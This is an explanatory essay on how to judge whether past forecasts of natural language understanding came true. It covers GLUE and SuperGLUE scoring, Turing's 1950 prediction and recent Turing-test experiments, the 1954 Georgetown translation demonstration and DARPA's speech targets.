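# Evaluating whether past forecasts of natural language understanding progress were fulfilled

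## What these forecasts say and how one is checked

Natural language understanding (NLU) is a system's ability to extract and use the meaning of text. Researchers usually test it by asking the system questions about a text. People have forecast when computers would reach some level of this ability since at least 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing made a prediction about machine conversation at the end of the century. Many of the predicted dates have passed, so in principle anyone can look up how the forecasts turned out.

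Checking these forecasts is difficult in practice. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that most past predictions about AI were informal and had vague targets, and that nobody tracked them systematically. Their RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, was drafted by language models under human direction. Researchers later built precise tests, but these often measure something narrower than what the forecasters had in mind.

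### The goal and the tests

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, called the human ability to understand language "general, flexible, and robust", and complained that most models of the time were none of these. A typical model did one task, such as sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and did poorly on text from another domain. They wanted a single model that could learn many language tasks and understand language beyond superficial links between inputs and outputs. Bowman, a co-author of that paper, put the goal more simply in his 2020 slides, *Evaluating Recent Progress Toward General-Purpose Language Understanding Models*, asking for a model that "already understands English when it starts learning a new task".

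Nobody can measure that directly, so researchers use benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, and *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) says its purpose is to estimate what a system can do within a specific domain. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) assembled one benchmark, SuperGLUE, from eight existing English tasks as a harder successor to GLUE. In one easy item, the system receives the sentence "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and has to pick whether the cause was that the sun was rising or that the grass was cut. The task has 500 such test items, and the score is the percentage of right answers. With two options per item, blind guessing earns about 50%, so a score of 60% is only about 10 points above chance.

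GLUE and SuperGLUE each average their task scores into one number. Developers run their system on the test items and upload its answers to a website, which scores them and ranks the entries on a public leaderboard. The state of the art is the best published score at a given date. The human baseline is the score that a stated group of people got on the same benchmark under stated conditions. According to Bowman, researchers set the GLUE baseline by training crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online), collecting several answers to each item and taking the majority vote. A system reported to have beaten humans on GLUE therefore scored higher than the crowdworkers' majority answers.

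The score also depends on how much help the model had. One form of help is fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task being tested. SuperGLUE supplies 400 such examples for the task with the shadow on the grass and about 101,000 for a task built on news articles. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so developers may end up with a separate version for each task.

In few-shot testing, a model receives a few solved examples in its prompt, the text it takes as input, and is not retrained. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's GPT-3 was tested this way on SuperGLUE and many other tests in 2020, and also with one example or none.

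Fine-tuned models can fulfill the forecast "a model will match people on this benchmark" while few-shot models still fall short. A forecaster who imagined a machine picking up new tasks from brief instructions, as people do, would probably want the few-shot result. Someone who only wanted a working tool might not care which kind of model succeeded.

A benchmark is saturated when the top scores are so near the ceiling that it no longer separates systems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes saturation from reaching the human baseline, because models can pass that baseline and still differ measurably from one another. The paper compares the gap between the first and fifth best scores on each of 60 language-model benchmarks with the gap that chance variation might produce, and finds high or very high saturation on 29. That count depends on the decision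 to reduce the influence of test size by using the square root of the number of items. With the raw number, only about 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same saturation category, although their ranking barely changes.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts leading models at or above the human baseline on two older language tests, SuperGLUE and MMLU (an exam covering 57 subjects). Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, likewise describe the tests GLUE, SuperGLUE and SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages) as saturated.

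### The forms a forecast takes

The loosest form of forecast is a sentence in prose. When Wang and colleagues released SuperGLUE, the best system trailed people by nearly eight points on one of its tasks, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote that they expected the remaining gap "to be difficult to close", but gave no date or measure of difficulty. A checker can find out how long the gap lasted, but not whether eighteen months of work by several large companies would count as "difficult".

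Some forecasts also give a year by which the target will be met, as Turing's and most of the famous ones do. The deadline settles when to check the forecast, but the target is as vague as before, and a reader still can't tell whether the forecaster was nearly certain or just thought the outcome more likely than not.

Surveys produce a median, the middle answer when all the answers are sorted by date. About half of the respondents expected the event sooner and about half later, so an early arrival counts against some of them and in favour of others. Medians also depend a good deal on the question asked. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median estimate gave an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, by 2047. The same survey's median for "full automation of labor" was 2116, so a checker who confused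 the two questions would be off by 69 years.

Forecasts are easiest to check when they attach a probability to a precise question. For example, *By May 2020, will a single language model obtain an average score* (2019), on the public forecasting site Metaculus, asked whether one model would average 90% or more on SuperGLUE by that month. The question had a resolution criterion, a written rule for what outcome, by what date and from what source, makes the forecast true. The combined forecast of 74 participants gave this outcome an 85% probability, but it did not happen.

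That miss doesn't refute the 85% forecast, since events with a 15% chance sometimes happen. It takes many such questions to judge a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen.

A forecaster can also spread probability over a range of dates or scores, for instance by giving a 90% chance that next June's best score will be between 60 and 80. If the result were 85, we would know how far off the forecast was. We would also know that it was too low, while a yes-or-no question wouldn't tell us the direction of the error.

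### From claim to verdict

Whatever its form, a forecast passes through the same chain of judgement on its way to a verdict.

| Link | What the checker has to settle |
|---|---|
| Claim | What the forecaster asserted, and in which sense of the words |
| Criterion | Which outcome would make the claim true |
| Measurement | Which test, and which result on it, stands in for that outcome |
| Human comparison | Which people set the bar, and under what conditions |
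| What the test shows | Whether a high score comes from the ability or from something else |
| Date | When the deadline fell, and which day the result counts from |
| Score | How much credit or blame the forecaster gets |

Suppose that someone wrote in 2015, "by 2021 a program will read as well as people," and that two careful checkers, one lenient and one strict, assess this forecast. The forecast is invented, but the results below are real.

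The lenient and strict checkers interpret the claim differently. "To read" might mean answering questions about a few sentences, or following a novel and noticing that the narrator is lying. "A program" could mean one research system that succeeded once, or something an ordinary person can use. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists and when it is deployed in widely used products, and warn that forecasters often seem to disagree when they are predicting different stages. The lenient checker accepts a research system that reads short English texts, while the strict checker requires a program that can read anything a literate adult reads.

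The lenient checker requires an overall benchmark score at or above the human baseline, while the strict checker requires this on every part of the benchmark. Both must narrow the claim to test it. Sarma and colleagues note that on forecasting sites, concrete criteria narrow the claim and make it easier to fulfil. Criteria written after the fact tend to do the same, so a checker who picks whichever benchmark is handy will probably lean towards judging that the forecast came true.

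A lenient checker can take the overall GLUE score as the measurement and stop there. By the start of July 2019, the best system had scored 88.4, against a human baseline of 87.1. A strict checker would also look at the scores on individual tasks, where the system was ahead of people on only four of nine. The strict checker might also object that GLUE is a limited test of reading because its items are single sentences or pairs of sentences.

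The numbers used to check a forecast should come from the benchmark's own records. Keller and Eisenmann write that GLUE was already saturating with BERT, Google's 2018 language model, and that models came close to 100%. But Wang and colleagues, who ran the benchmark, report a score of 80.2 for BERT. Anyone who relied on Keller and Eisenmann's account to date human-level reading would place it too early.

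Whether models have beaten humans on GLUE can depend on which human comparison is used. In mid-2019, models narrowly passed the human score of 87.1, which came from crowdworkers. That same month, they were far behind humans on GLUE's diagnostic set, which is made up of hand-built sentence pairs that isolate features of language such as double negation. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, models scored 0.42, while six NLP researchers averaged 0.80. The two comparisons use different items as well as different people, so the researchers' expertise can't explain the whole gap. Still, a checker who reports only the crowdworker comparison omits a result that readers would want to know.

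A high score does not always show that a model has the ability being tested, because some test items contain a shortcut, a pattern that gives the right answer without that ability. Wang and colleagues found one in an early release of a GLUE task. It let models solve an easier problem than the intended one, and they had to replace the data.

Even without shortcuts, a model can score well on average and still fail in odd ways. Bowman's example is that eating pizza with olives implies eating the olives, but eating pizza with friends doesn't imply eating the friends. T5, a leading model of the time, scored ten points below people on items that depend on phrases like these. Bowman also worries that on items where people disagree, a model may be better than any one person at guessing the majority answer. It could then beat the human baseline without reading any better.

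"By 2021" can mean before the year begins or before it ends. A record set in the first week of January 2021 would miss the first deadline but meet the second by almost a year. The difference doesn't matter under a lenient test, because a result from July 2019 meets both deadlines. Under a harder test, whether the forecast was fulfilled could depend on which deadline is used.

The last step is to score the forecast. The invented forecaster gave no probability, so a checker has to either treat "will" as certainty or record only whether the forecast was right. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), and lower is better. A 70% forecast would score 0.09 if the event happened and 0.49 if it didn't. Treating "will" as certainty would change those scores to 0 and 1, so if the forecaster meant 70%, that assumption would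 roughly double the penalty for being wrong.

The two checkers reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. The lenient checker concludes that the forecast came true about a year and a half early. The strict checker takes the deadline as the end of 2020 and concludes from the diagnostic results and Bowman's remark that the models "still fail frequently, sometimes in bizarre ways" that the forecast did not come true.

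### Two verdicts on one forecast

Much of this disagreement becomes easier to handle if the checker asks separately whether a forecast was fulfilled as worded and whether it was fulfilled in intent. A forecast is fulfilled as worded if the outcome satisfies its literal terms, and in intent if the outcome shows the ability that the forecaster meant the test to measure. For example, a forecast that some system would top the human baseline on GLUE by the end of 2020 was fulfilled as worded. If the forecaster meant that machines would by then understand English about as well as people do, the pizza example is evidence that the forecast was not fulfilled in intent.

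In the same set of slides, Bowman reports that models outperform non-expert humans on nearly all established NLU tests and writes, "We clearly haven't solved NLU". Models have improved enormously since 2020, but what benchmark performance reveals about the underlying cognition is still highly disputed, according to Keller and Eisenmann.

A forecast can also fail as worded but be fulfilled in intent. One that names a single leaderboard may fail because developers lost interest and stopped submitting to it, even though their models could do everything the forecaster had hoped for. But Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a benchmark is a valid measure of a clearly defined ability, scores that converge near its ceiling may indicate real mastery. In that case, the literal result also shows whether the forecast was fulfilled in intent.

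Judging a forecast by its intent is prone to hindsight. After a machine passes a test, a checker may decide that the forecaster must have meant something harder, so the checker needs evidence from the time, such as the surrounding text or the forecaster's own examples. Judging by wording is difficult because many forecasts are too vague. "Read as well as people", for example, contains no literal terms that a leaderboard result could satisfy. The lenient checker who says this forecast came true is applying their own criterion, and the verdict holds for the original forecast only if that criterion is a fair translation of it.

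## Turning an old prediction into a claim that can be tested

To check a forecast, a judge has to know which ability the forecaster meant, how well a system had to perform, by what date, what test would measure it, where the result would come from, and who would decide doubtful cases. Few old predictions specify all six. The judge has to fill in whatever is missing, so the verdict depends partly on the judge's choices.

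It is easy to leave the level of performance vague without noticing. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked four groups of experts when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They later wrote that they might have done better to specify whether "most" meant most professions or the professions that most people work in. A machine that could do thousands of rare jobs but couldn't drive, cook or sell would satisfy only the first meaning, so anyone who scores the experts' answers will have to choose between the two.

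If the forecaster gave no test conditions, the judge has to choose the testers, the length of the test and the help the machine may have. If the forecaster wrote only "within a few years", the judge also has to set a deadline. When the forecast names no source, the judge can choose among contests, papers and press releases, which often disagree. Naming a single contest is also risky, because the judge has no result to use if the organisers cancel it. If nobody is assigned to judge the forecast, whoever announces the result usually judges it too.

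### What Turing predicted

Turing's forecast is unusually complete for its age. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes an "imitation game" in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He proposed this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss.

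Later in the paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ to play the game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. Random guessing would be right half the time, so the forecast could be fulfilled even if interrogators did much better than chance, as long as the machine fooled them in at least three games out of ten.

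Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that these figures, which many people treat as the pass mark of the Turing test, belong to a separate prediction, and that Turing's own criterion was the comparison with the game between a man and a woman. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists three ways of scoring the test: by the 70% figure, by whether the machine does better than chance at convincing the interrogator, and by the comparison with the man and woman. It adds that Turing never said how many games to play. A check of the 1950 forecast should use the 70% figure, whereas anyone judging whether a machine has "passed the Turing test" has to choose among the three rules.

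The storage figure is also part of the forecast. Turing defined storage capacity as the base-two logarithm of the number of states a machine can be in, which is the number of binary digits it can store. His figure of 10⁹ is therefore about 125 megabytes, some 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester computer he used as an example. He was about right on the hardware, since an ordinary desktop computer in 2000 had roughly that much working memory.

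Turing didn't specify where the result would come from or who would decide whether his prediction had come true. He also wrote that the feat would be "possible", which could be true even if nobody had done it, so a very generous judge could excuse any failure by saying that nobody had tried hard enough. Surveys that ask when a task will be "feasible" have the same problem.

The same passage contains a second forecast, which is much harder to check. Turing expected that by the end of the century "one will be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". This is a claim about educated opinion, so the obvious evidence would be an opinion poll from around 2000. Turing opened the paper by calling it absurd to use a Gallup poll to settle whether machines can think, but that objection doesn't apply to a forecast about opinion.

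### The verdict in 2000

The closest thing to a test at the deadline was the Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which programs tried to pass as people. Dartmouth College hosted it in early 2000 at a conference named after the date in Turing's prediction, and The Dartmouth's *College hosts computer IQ contest* (2000) reported that the humans beat the programs. In *The Status and Future of the Turing Test* (2001), Moor, the philosopher who coordinated the event, judged the 70% prediction disconfirmed, citing both the contest and the absence of any serious competitor from AI research.

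The forecast failed at its deadline, although a generous judge could object that the contest attracted weak entrants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* reports that the entrants were designed to win the minor prize for the year's best competitor, and that simple lines of questioning exposed them. But it also reports that leading researchers called the contest an embarrassment because the field was still so far from a program that could hold a decent five-minute conversation. That makes it hard to believe that a capable program was possible and nobody had bothered to write it.

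Even if "about fifty years" could mean fifty-five or sixty, the forecast still wasn't fulfilled. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Man or Computer?*, programs came closest at the 2008 Loebner contest, where the best one fooled 3 of 12 judges, or 25%.

### Eugene Goostman

The University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (June 2014) announced that Eugene Goostman, a program posing as a 13-year-old boy, had passed the Turing test. The organisers counted a program as passing if judges mistook it for a human more than 30% of the time in five-minute conversations. Each of the 30 judges questioned the program and a person in parallel, and 10 mistook the program for a human. Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* reported that AI experts, including an Imperial professor, rejected the claim.

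The format was close to what Turing described, but its weakness was the small number of judges. If one of the judges it fooled had decided differently, Eugene would have scored exactly 30% and failed the organisers' rule. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the result, runs from about 19% to 51%. Even a program that fooled only one judge in four on average would fool ten or more out of thirty about a fifth of the time.

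Eugene had also competed before 2014. The blog post *Eugene Goostman has done it again!* reports that the program convinced 29.17% of judges at Bletchley Park in 2012, just under the 30% threshold. Five programs competed in 2014, and each additional program or event made it more likely that some program would cross 30% by luck.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also objects to small trials and cites two earlier examples. A program called PC Therapist fooled half its judges in 1991, and Cleverbot did even better in 2011. If a small contest is enough, then PC Therapist fulfilled Turing's forecast nine years early. The Reading organisers could answer that their conversations were unrestricted, whereas the 1991 contest limited each program to one topic. That distinction is fair, but their sample was still small.

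Some critics thought the child persona was a cheat because it excused ignorance and poor English. Turing would probably have allowed it. In a 1952 radio discussion, he said that the machine was "permitted all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like". The philosopher Diane Proudfoot quotes this remark in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, but she denies that Eugene passed. Even a pass in 2014 would have come fourteen years after Turing's date.

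### The controlled experiments

Psychologists using larger samples produced better evidence. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), participants talked to one partner for five minutes and then said whether it was human. They judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, real people 67%, and ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s, 22%.

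These numbers can't be compared directly with Turing's 70%, because interrogators can also be wrong about the humans. If half of the partners were people and the other half were GPT-4, interrogators would be right in 46% of the machine conversations and 67% of the human ones, or about 57% overall. The same calculation for ELIZA gives 72.5%, which is close to Turing's 70% even though ELIZA mostly turns the user's statements into questions.

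"Human or Not? A Gamified Approach to the Turing Test" describes a much bigger one-partner game, in which over 1.5 million players identified their partner correctly 68% of the time. This is two points below Turing's 70% limit, but the chats lasted two minutes instead of five.

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) restored the choice between two players. The researchers recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human "witness". The interrogator saw two conversations side by side, one with a person and one with a machine, and had up to five minutes to pick the human. The researchers analysed 1,023 games.

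The machines were ELIZA, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. Some versions received a "persona" prompt to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The "no persona" versions received background information and were told to convince the interrogator that they were human. A machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator judged it to be the human, so Turing's forecast requires a win rate of at least 30%.

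| Machine | Win rate, Prolific | Win rate, undergraduates | Reaches 30%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 75.5% | 69.2% | With both groups |
| LLaMa, persona | 64.7% | 45.4% | With both groups |
| LLaMa, no persona | 47.1% | 26.4% | Prolific only |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 42.1% | 27.7% | Prolific only |
| ELIZA | 27.4% | 18.3% | With neither |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 25.4% | 16.7% | With neither |

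Overall, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person in 73% of its games. They were right only 27% of the time, which is far below Turing's ceiling and well below chance. This result came about 25 years later than Turing predicted.

ELIZA, a 1960s program, won 20 of its 73 games against Prolific interrogators, and two more wins would have put it just over the 30% line. Passing that line is therefore weak evidence of language ability. Jones and Bergen set a harder standard, that interrogators should do no better than chance, and used ELIZA to confirm that the interrogators could identify a weak machine.

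### Conditions that would alter the verdict

People tend to forget the storage condition in Turing's forecast. LLaMa has 405 billion parameters, the numbers it learns in training. Even if each took up a single binary digit, the model would need about 400 times the capacity Turing specified. ELIZA would fit easily within that capacity, but it missed the target. A judge who applies the forecast literally would have to say that these experiments leave it unfulfilled. Most judges would probably treat the storage figure as a side estimate, but they should say so, because the figure is part of the forecast.

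The result also depends on the prompt. Without the persona, whether GPT-4.5 reaches 30% depends on who is asking the questions. For this forecast it seems right to count the result with the best prompt, since Turing said only that it would be possible to program a computer to do this, and writing a prompt is a kind of programming. A prediction that machines would pass for human without a persona prompt would deserve a different verdict.

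More time made little difference. In a second experiment with 396 games of a full 15 minutes, GPT-5 won 59%, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. Changing the language didn't help interrogators either. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports 36 games in Finnish, in which 17 final judgements were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. Even if all three undecided interrogators had guessed correctly, only 56% of the judgements would have been right.

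Different interrogators might do better. Jones and Bergen did not test experts in AI or psychology, pay people for correct answers or train them with feedback. The most accurate interrogators in their study typed strange things or told the machine to ignore its instructions, but few people tried this. Small talk was much more common, and only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, like the arithmetic and chess in Turing's examples. Trained experts could well push the machines' pass rate below 30%. But they wouldn't be Turing's "average interrogator", so their success would be evidence against a broader claim that machines can pass for human, not against the 1950 forecast.

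The number of players also changes what a score means. *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel‐paired imitation game* distinguishes the three-player game of 1950 from a one-to-one version that Turing described on the radio two years later. In the same broadcast, according to IEEE Spectrum, he also predicted that it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred.

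Proudfoot takes this remark as Turing's real prediction about passing the test. If so, he may have been too pessimistic in 1952. The recent games had no banned topics, and the models with a persona prompt won most of their games more than 25 years before 2052, although a longer examination by skilled questioners might be closer to what he had in mind. His 1950 forecast, by contrast, looks too optimistic. Müller and Bostrom report another cautious forecast, in which people attending a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence gave a 50% chance of a machine passing a Turing test by 2040.

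### The translation claims of 1954

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer translating Russian sentences into English. It had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules for tasks such as reversing two words or choosing between two meanings. *Electronic Translation* (1954), a report in the Journal of the Franklin Institute, called it "an unqualified success".

Leon Dostert, the Georgetown linguist behind the project, predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence" the electronic conversion of meaning "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact". He also warned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English book out at the other.

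The prediction's deadline is clear enough, between January 1957 and January 1959, but its other terms are vague. Dostert didn't say how accurate the translations had to be, whether a human editor could correct them, or what they could cost. "Important functional areas" might mean all of chemistry or a few kinds of military report. "May well be" could mean a probability anywhere from perhaps 40% to 80%.

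Newspapers made the claim bolder. Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, quotes the Christian Science Monitor's report that IBM and Georgetown expected machines to be "translating all languages with equal aplomb and dispatch" within a few years. Dostert's forecast covered only "several languages" and "important functional areas", so a checker who scores the newspaper's sentence is scoring a different forecast.

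People often cite the 1966 ALPAC report, *Language and Machines*, as the verdict on these promises. The US National Academy of Sciences had set up the ALPAC committee to advise the agencies funding the research. The report defined machine translation as a computer turning source text into useful output without human translation or editing. The committee found that nobody had achieved this for general scientific text, and it saw no early prospect of it. Where Georgetown had used human editors to correct the output, the committee found the result slightly slower and more expensive than ordinary human translation.

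ALPAC added a level and a condition that Dostert had not specified. This was reasonable for a committee deciding what to fund, but a more lenient judge could accept rough translations in one technical field, which scientists can use even when the English is poor. Georgetown's system began providing such translations at a Euratom research centre in Italy in 1963 and at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee in 1964. Both dates are after January 1959, so Dostert's forecast missed its deadline under either reading, and the required quality only affects how badly it missed.

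### DARPA's targets for speech

When the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, then called ARPA) funded research on speech understanding from 1971 to 1976, a study group led by the computer scientist Allen Newell wrote down at the start what a successful system would do. It would handle connected speech from many cooperative speakers, in a quiet room with a good microphone, using a vocabulary of 1,000 words. The speakers would keep to an artificial grammar and a narrow task. The system would make fewer than 10% semantic errors, so it could mishear a word as long as it got the meaning of the sentence right. The group also gave a rough probability, a "moderate chance of success".

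| | Turing, 1950 | Dostert, 1954 | DARPA study group, 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Playing the imitation game | Converting meaning between languages | Understanding spoken sentences |
| Level | Interrogator right at most 70% of the time | Not stated | Under 10% semantic error |
| Conditions | Five minutes, average interrogator, storage of 10⁹ | "Important functional areas" | 1,000 words, quiet room, artificial grammar |
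| Deadline | About 2000 | 1957 to 1959 | 1976 |
| Source of the result | Not stated | Not stated | Demonstrations by the funded teams |

Carnegie Mellon University's system, Harpy, had a vocabulary of 1,011 words. In the 1976 tests, five speakers asked it for documents from a collection, and it got the meaning wrong in about 5% of sentences. In his 1977 review of the programme, Dennis Klatt concluded that Harpy had met the targets. The other teams fell well short. The engineering firm BBN's system understood 44% of its sentences, and System Development Corporation's understood 24%.

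People still argued about whether the programme had succeeded, largely because the study group had allowed an artificial grammar without saying how restrictive it could be. Harpy's grammar allowed an average of about 33 words to come next at any point in a sentence, compared with 196 for BBN's system, so Harpy had far fewer possibilities to tell apart. Harpy did achieve its 95%, but BBN had attempted a harder problem. Historians also report that people at DARPA had hoped for something closer to a machine that takes ordinary spoken commands, and the agency did not fund the planned follow-on programme.

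The target was fulfilled as worded, but whether it was fulfilled in intent is open to dispute. This dispute is far narrower than the one over machine translation, because both sides could accept the error rate, the vocabulary and the date, and disagree only about one condition that the study group had left open.

### Writing a criterion after the event

Most old forecasts, like Dostert's and unlike DARPA's, lack a criterion for fulfilment, so the judge has to write one decades later. The main safeguard is to write it before looking at the results. The judge should copy the forecast in full, note what the forecaster said elsewhere at the time, and then write down which result would count, from which source, and how mixed evidence will be judged.

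It is hard to write an unbiased criterion for a famous forecast because everyone knows how it turned out. One way around this is to remove the name and date from the forecast and ask someone else to draft the criterion. Another is to write a single rule for a whole batch of forecasts, so that the judge can't adjust it for each one.

Experimenters do something similar when they preregister a study, which means filing their hypotheses and criteria before they collect data. *Cultural Competence in Context* reports a study in which the researchers had predicted that Finnish speakers would identify the machine more often than chance. The prediction was wrong, and because the researchers had already filed the criterion for a pass, they had to report that the machine passed. Otherwise, they could have decided afterwards that a proper test needed longer conversations.

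Trying the criterion on cases where the answer is already known also helps. A criterion for "converses like a person" is too lenient if ELIZA meets it and too strict if most people would fail it.

More than one judge should then apply the criterion, and they should record their verdicts before discussing them. In the study by Wellyanto and colleagues, four of the researchers sorted the interview material by consensus instead of working separately, so they could not measure how often they would have disagreed. They treat that part of the study as exploratory.

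When two readings of a forecast are both reasonable, the judge should publish a verdict on each. For Turing's forecast, the judge would report that it had not come true by 2000, that machines reached the predicted level of play about 25 years later, and that nobody in these experiments showed machines could do so within his storage limit.

### How the record gets distorted

Knowing the outcome changes how people read a forecast. After 1966, people could easily remember Dostert's "may well be" as a promise and forget his warning about the Russian book. The deadline was the only precise part of what he said, and calling him right but early, now that computers translate well, would ignore it.

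Judges also change the standard, sometimes making it easier to meet and sometimes harder. The University of Reading turned Turing's modest forecast into the pass mark for the whole test, which made passing easier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writing before the recent experiments, said that GPT-3 was not close to passing because it "neither perceives nor acts". GPT-3 may well have been far from passing, but Turing's game is played by typed messages, and he liked it because it kept physical abilities out of the contest.

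Selective quotation is another problem. Writers who want a story about overconfident AI researchers can quote Dostert's "five, perhaps three years", and they seldom mention that Turing said "at least 100 years" in 1952 or that one system met a five-year target set by a DARPA study group. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting today, and anecdotes easily fill the gap. A collection of famous failures can't show how often forecasters were wrong, because the examples were chosen for being failures. To estimate that, a checker has to score every forecast from a defined source, such as one survey or one forecasting site, including the dull ones.

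## Forecasts about GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE and SuperGLUE provide most of what the older forecasts lacked: a written scoring rule, a public list of results, and a human score for comparison. Starting in August 2019, people on Metaculus opened several questions about SuperGLUE. Their terms are far more exact than those of Turing's or Dostert's forecasts, but a handful of test items can still decide how a question resolves.

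### How the benchmarks produce a score

Wang and colleagues built GLUE from nine existing English datasets.

| GLUE task | What the system decides | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Whether a string of words is a grammatical sentence | Matthews correlation |
| SST-2 | Whether a sentence from a film review is favourable | Accuracy |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences from the news mean the same | Accuracy and F1 |
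| QQP | Whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | Accuracy and F1 |
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are, from 1 to 5 | Pearson and Spearman correlations |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither | Accuracy, on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence from Wikipedia answers a question | Accuracy |
| RTE | Whether one text implies another | Accuracy |
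| WNLI | What a pronoun refers to | Accuracy |

Accuracy, the percentage of right answers, can overstate a system's ability when one answer is much more common than the other, because always giving the common answer earns a good score. F1 reduces this problem by combining the share of the system's "yes" answers that are right with the share of the true "yes" items that it finds. The correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning that the system's answers are unrelated to the right ones. GLUE multiplies them by 100 to put them on the same scale as the other scores.

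For SuperGLUE, Wang and colleagues kept GLUE's two hardest tasks and added six others, after an open call that brought in about 30 proposals.

| SuperGLUE task | What the system decides | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | The answer to a yes-or-no question about a passage | Accuracy |
| CB | Whether a speaker is committed to the truth of a clause | Accuracy and F1 |
| COPA | The likelier cause or effect of an event | Accuracy |
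| MultiRC | Which candidate answers about a paragraph are true | F1 and exact match |
| ReCoRD | Which name fills a gap in a statement about a news story | F1 and exact match |
| RTE | Whether one text implies another | Accuracy |
| WiC | Whether a word has the same sense in two contexts | Accuracy |
| WSC | Whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | Accuracy |

SuperGLUE's designers tested the proposed tasks on BERT and on human workers, and dropped those where BERT scored close to or above the workers. They excluded one paraphrase dataset, for instance, because BERT scored 91.9% on it and the workers 84%. The wide gap between human and machine scores at SuperGLUE's launch was therefore partly a result of this selection. A forecaster who treated it as the gap in language understanding generally would have started from the wrong baseline.

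Exact match is a strict metric. In one MultiRC item, Susan invites five friends to a party, one of them is sick, and all five turn up. The system has to mark each of five candidate answers to "Did Susan's sick friend recover?" as true or false. It can earn partial credit on F1 if some of its marks are right, but it earns exact match credit only if all five are. On MultiRC, people scored 81.8 on F1 and only 51.9 on exact match.

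The server computes the overall score by averaging the metrics within any task that has two, then averaging all the tasks with equal weight. Wang and colleagues chose equal weights because they had no fair way of deciding which tasks mattered more. But SuperGLUE's Winograd task (WSC) has 146 test items and ReCoRD has about 10,000, so one pronoun in WSC counts as much as about 68 gaps in ReCoRD's news stories. Getting one more pronoun right raises the overall score by 100 ÷ 146 ÷ 8, or about 0.09 points.

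A program that always gives the most common answer, without reading anything, scores 47.1 on SuperGLUE, so the scale effectively starts there rather than at zero.

Developers can download the test items but not the answers. GLUE lets each user upload predictions twice a day, and SuperGLUE adds a limit of six uploads a month. Without such limits, a developer could test hundreds of slightly different versions of a system and keep the one that happened to do best on those items. SuperGLUE also forbids developers from using the unlabelled test items to build a system, or from letting a system share information between test items. Otherwise the rules are loose. Entrants may use almost any other data, and they may use different parameters for different tasks.

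### The scores from 2018 to 2021

| Date | System | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Best baseline in the GLUE paper | 70.0 |
| June 2018 | GPT (OpenAI) | 72.8 |
| October 2018 | BERT (Google) | 80.2 |
| | *Human baseline* | *87.1* |
| Early July 2019 | XLNet | 88.4 |
| October 2019 | T5 (Google) | 90.3 |
| January 2021 | DeBERTa (Microsoft) | 90.8 |

The T5 figure comes from *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), and the last figure comes from Microsoft's announcement of its DeBERTa model.

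Crowdworkers still beat the best systems on six of the nine tasks in late May 2019, so machines probably passed the human average in the six weeks before early July. Much of the final improvement came from the Winograd task. For most of GLUE's first year, no system scored above 65.1% on it, which is the score from always giving the same answer. New training methods then raised the best score to 90.4%. That rise is worth 2.8 points on the nine-task average, more than the leading system's 1.3-point lead over people.

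| Date | System | SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | BERT | 69.0 |
| May 2019 | BERT with extra training on related tasks | 71.5 |
| By October 2019 | RoBERTa (Facebook) | 84.6 |
| October 2019 | T5 | 88.9 |
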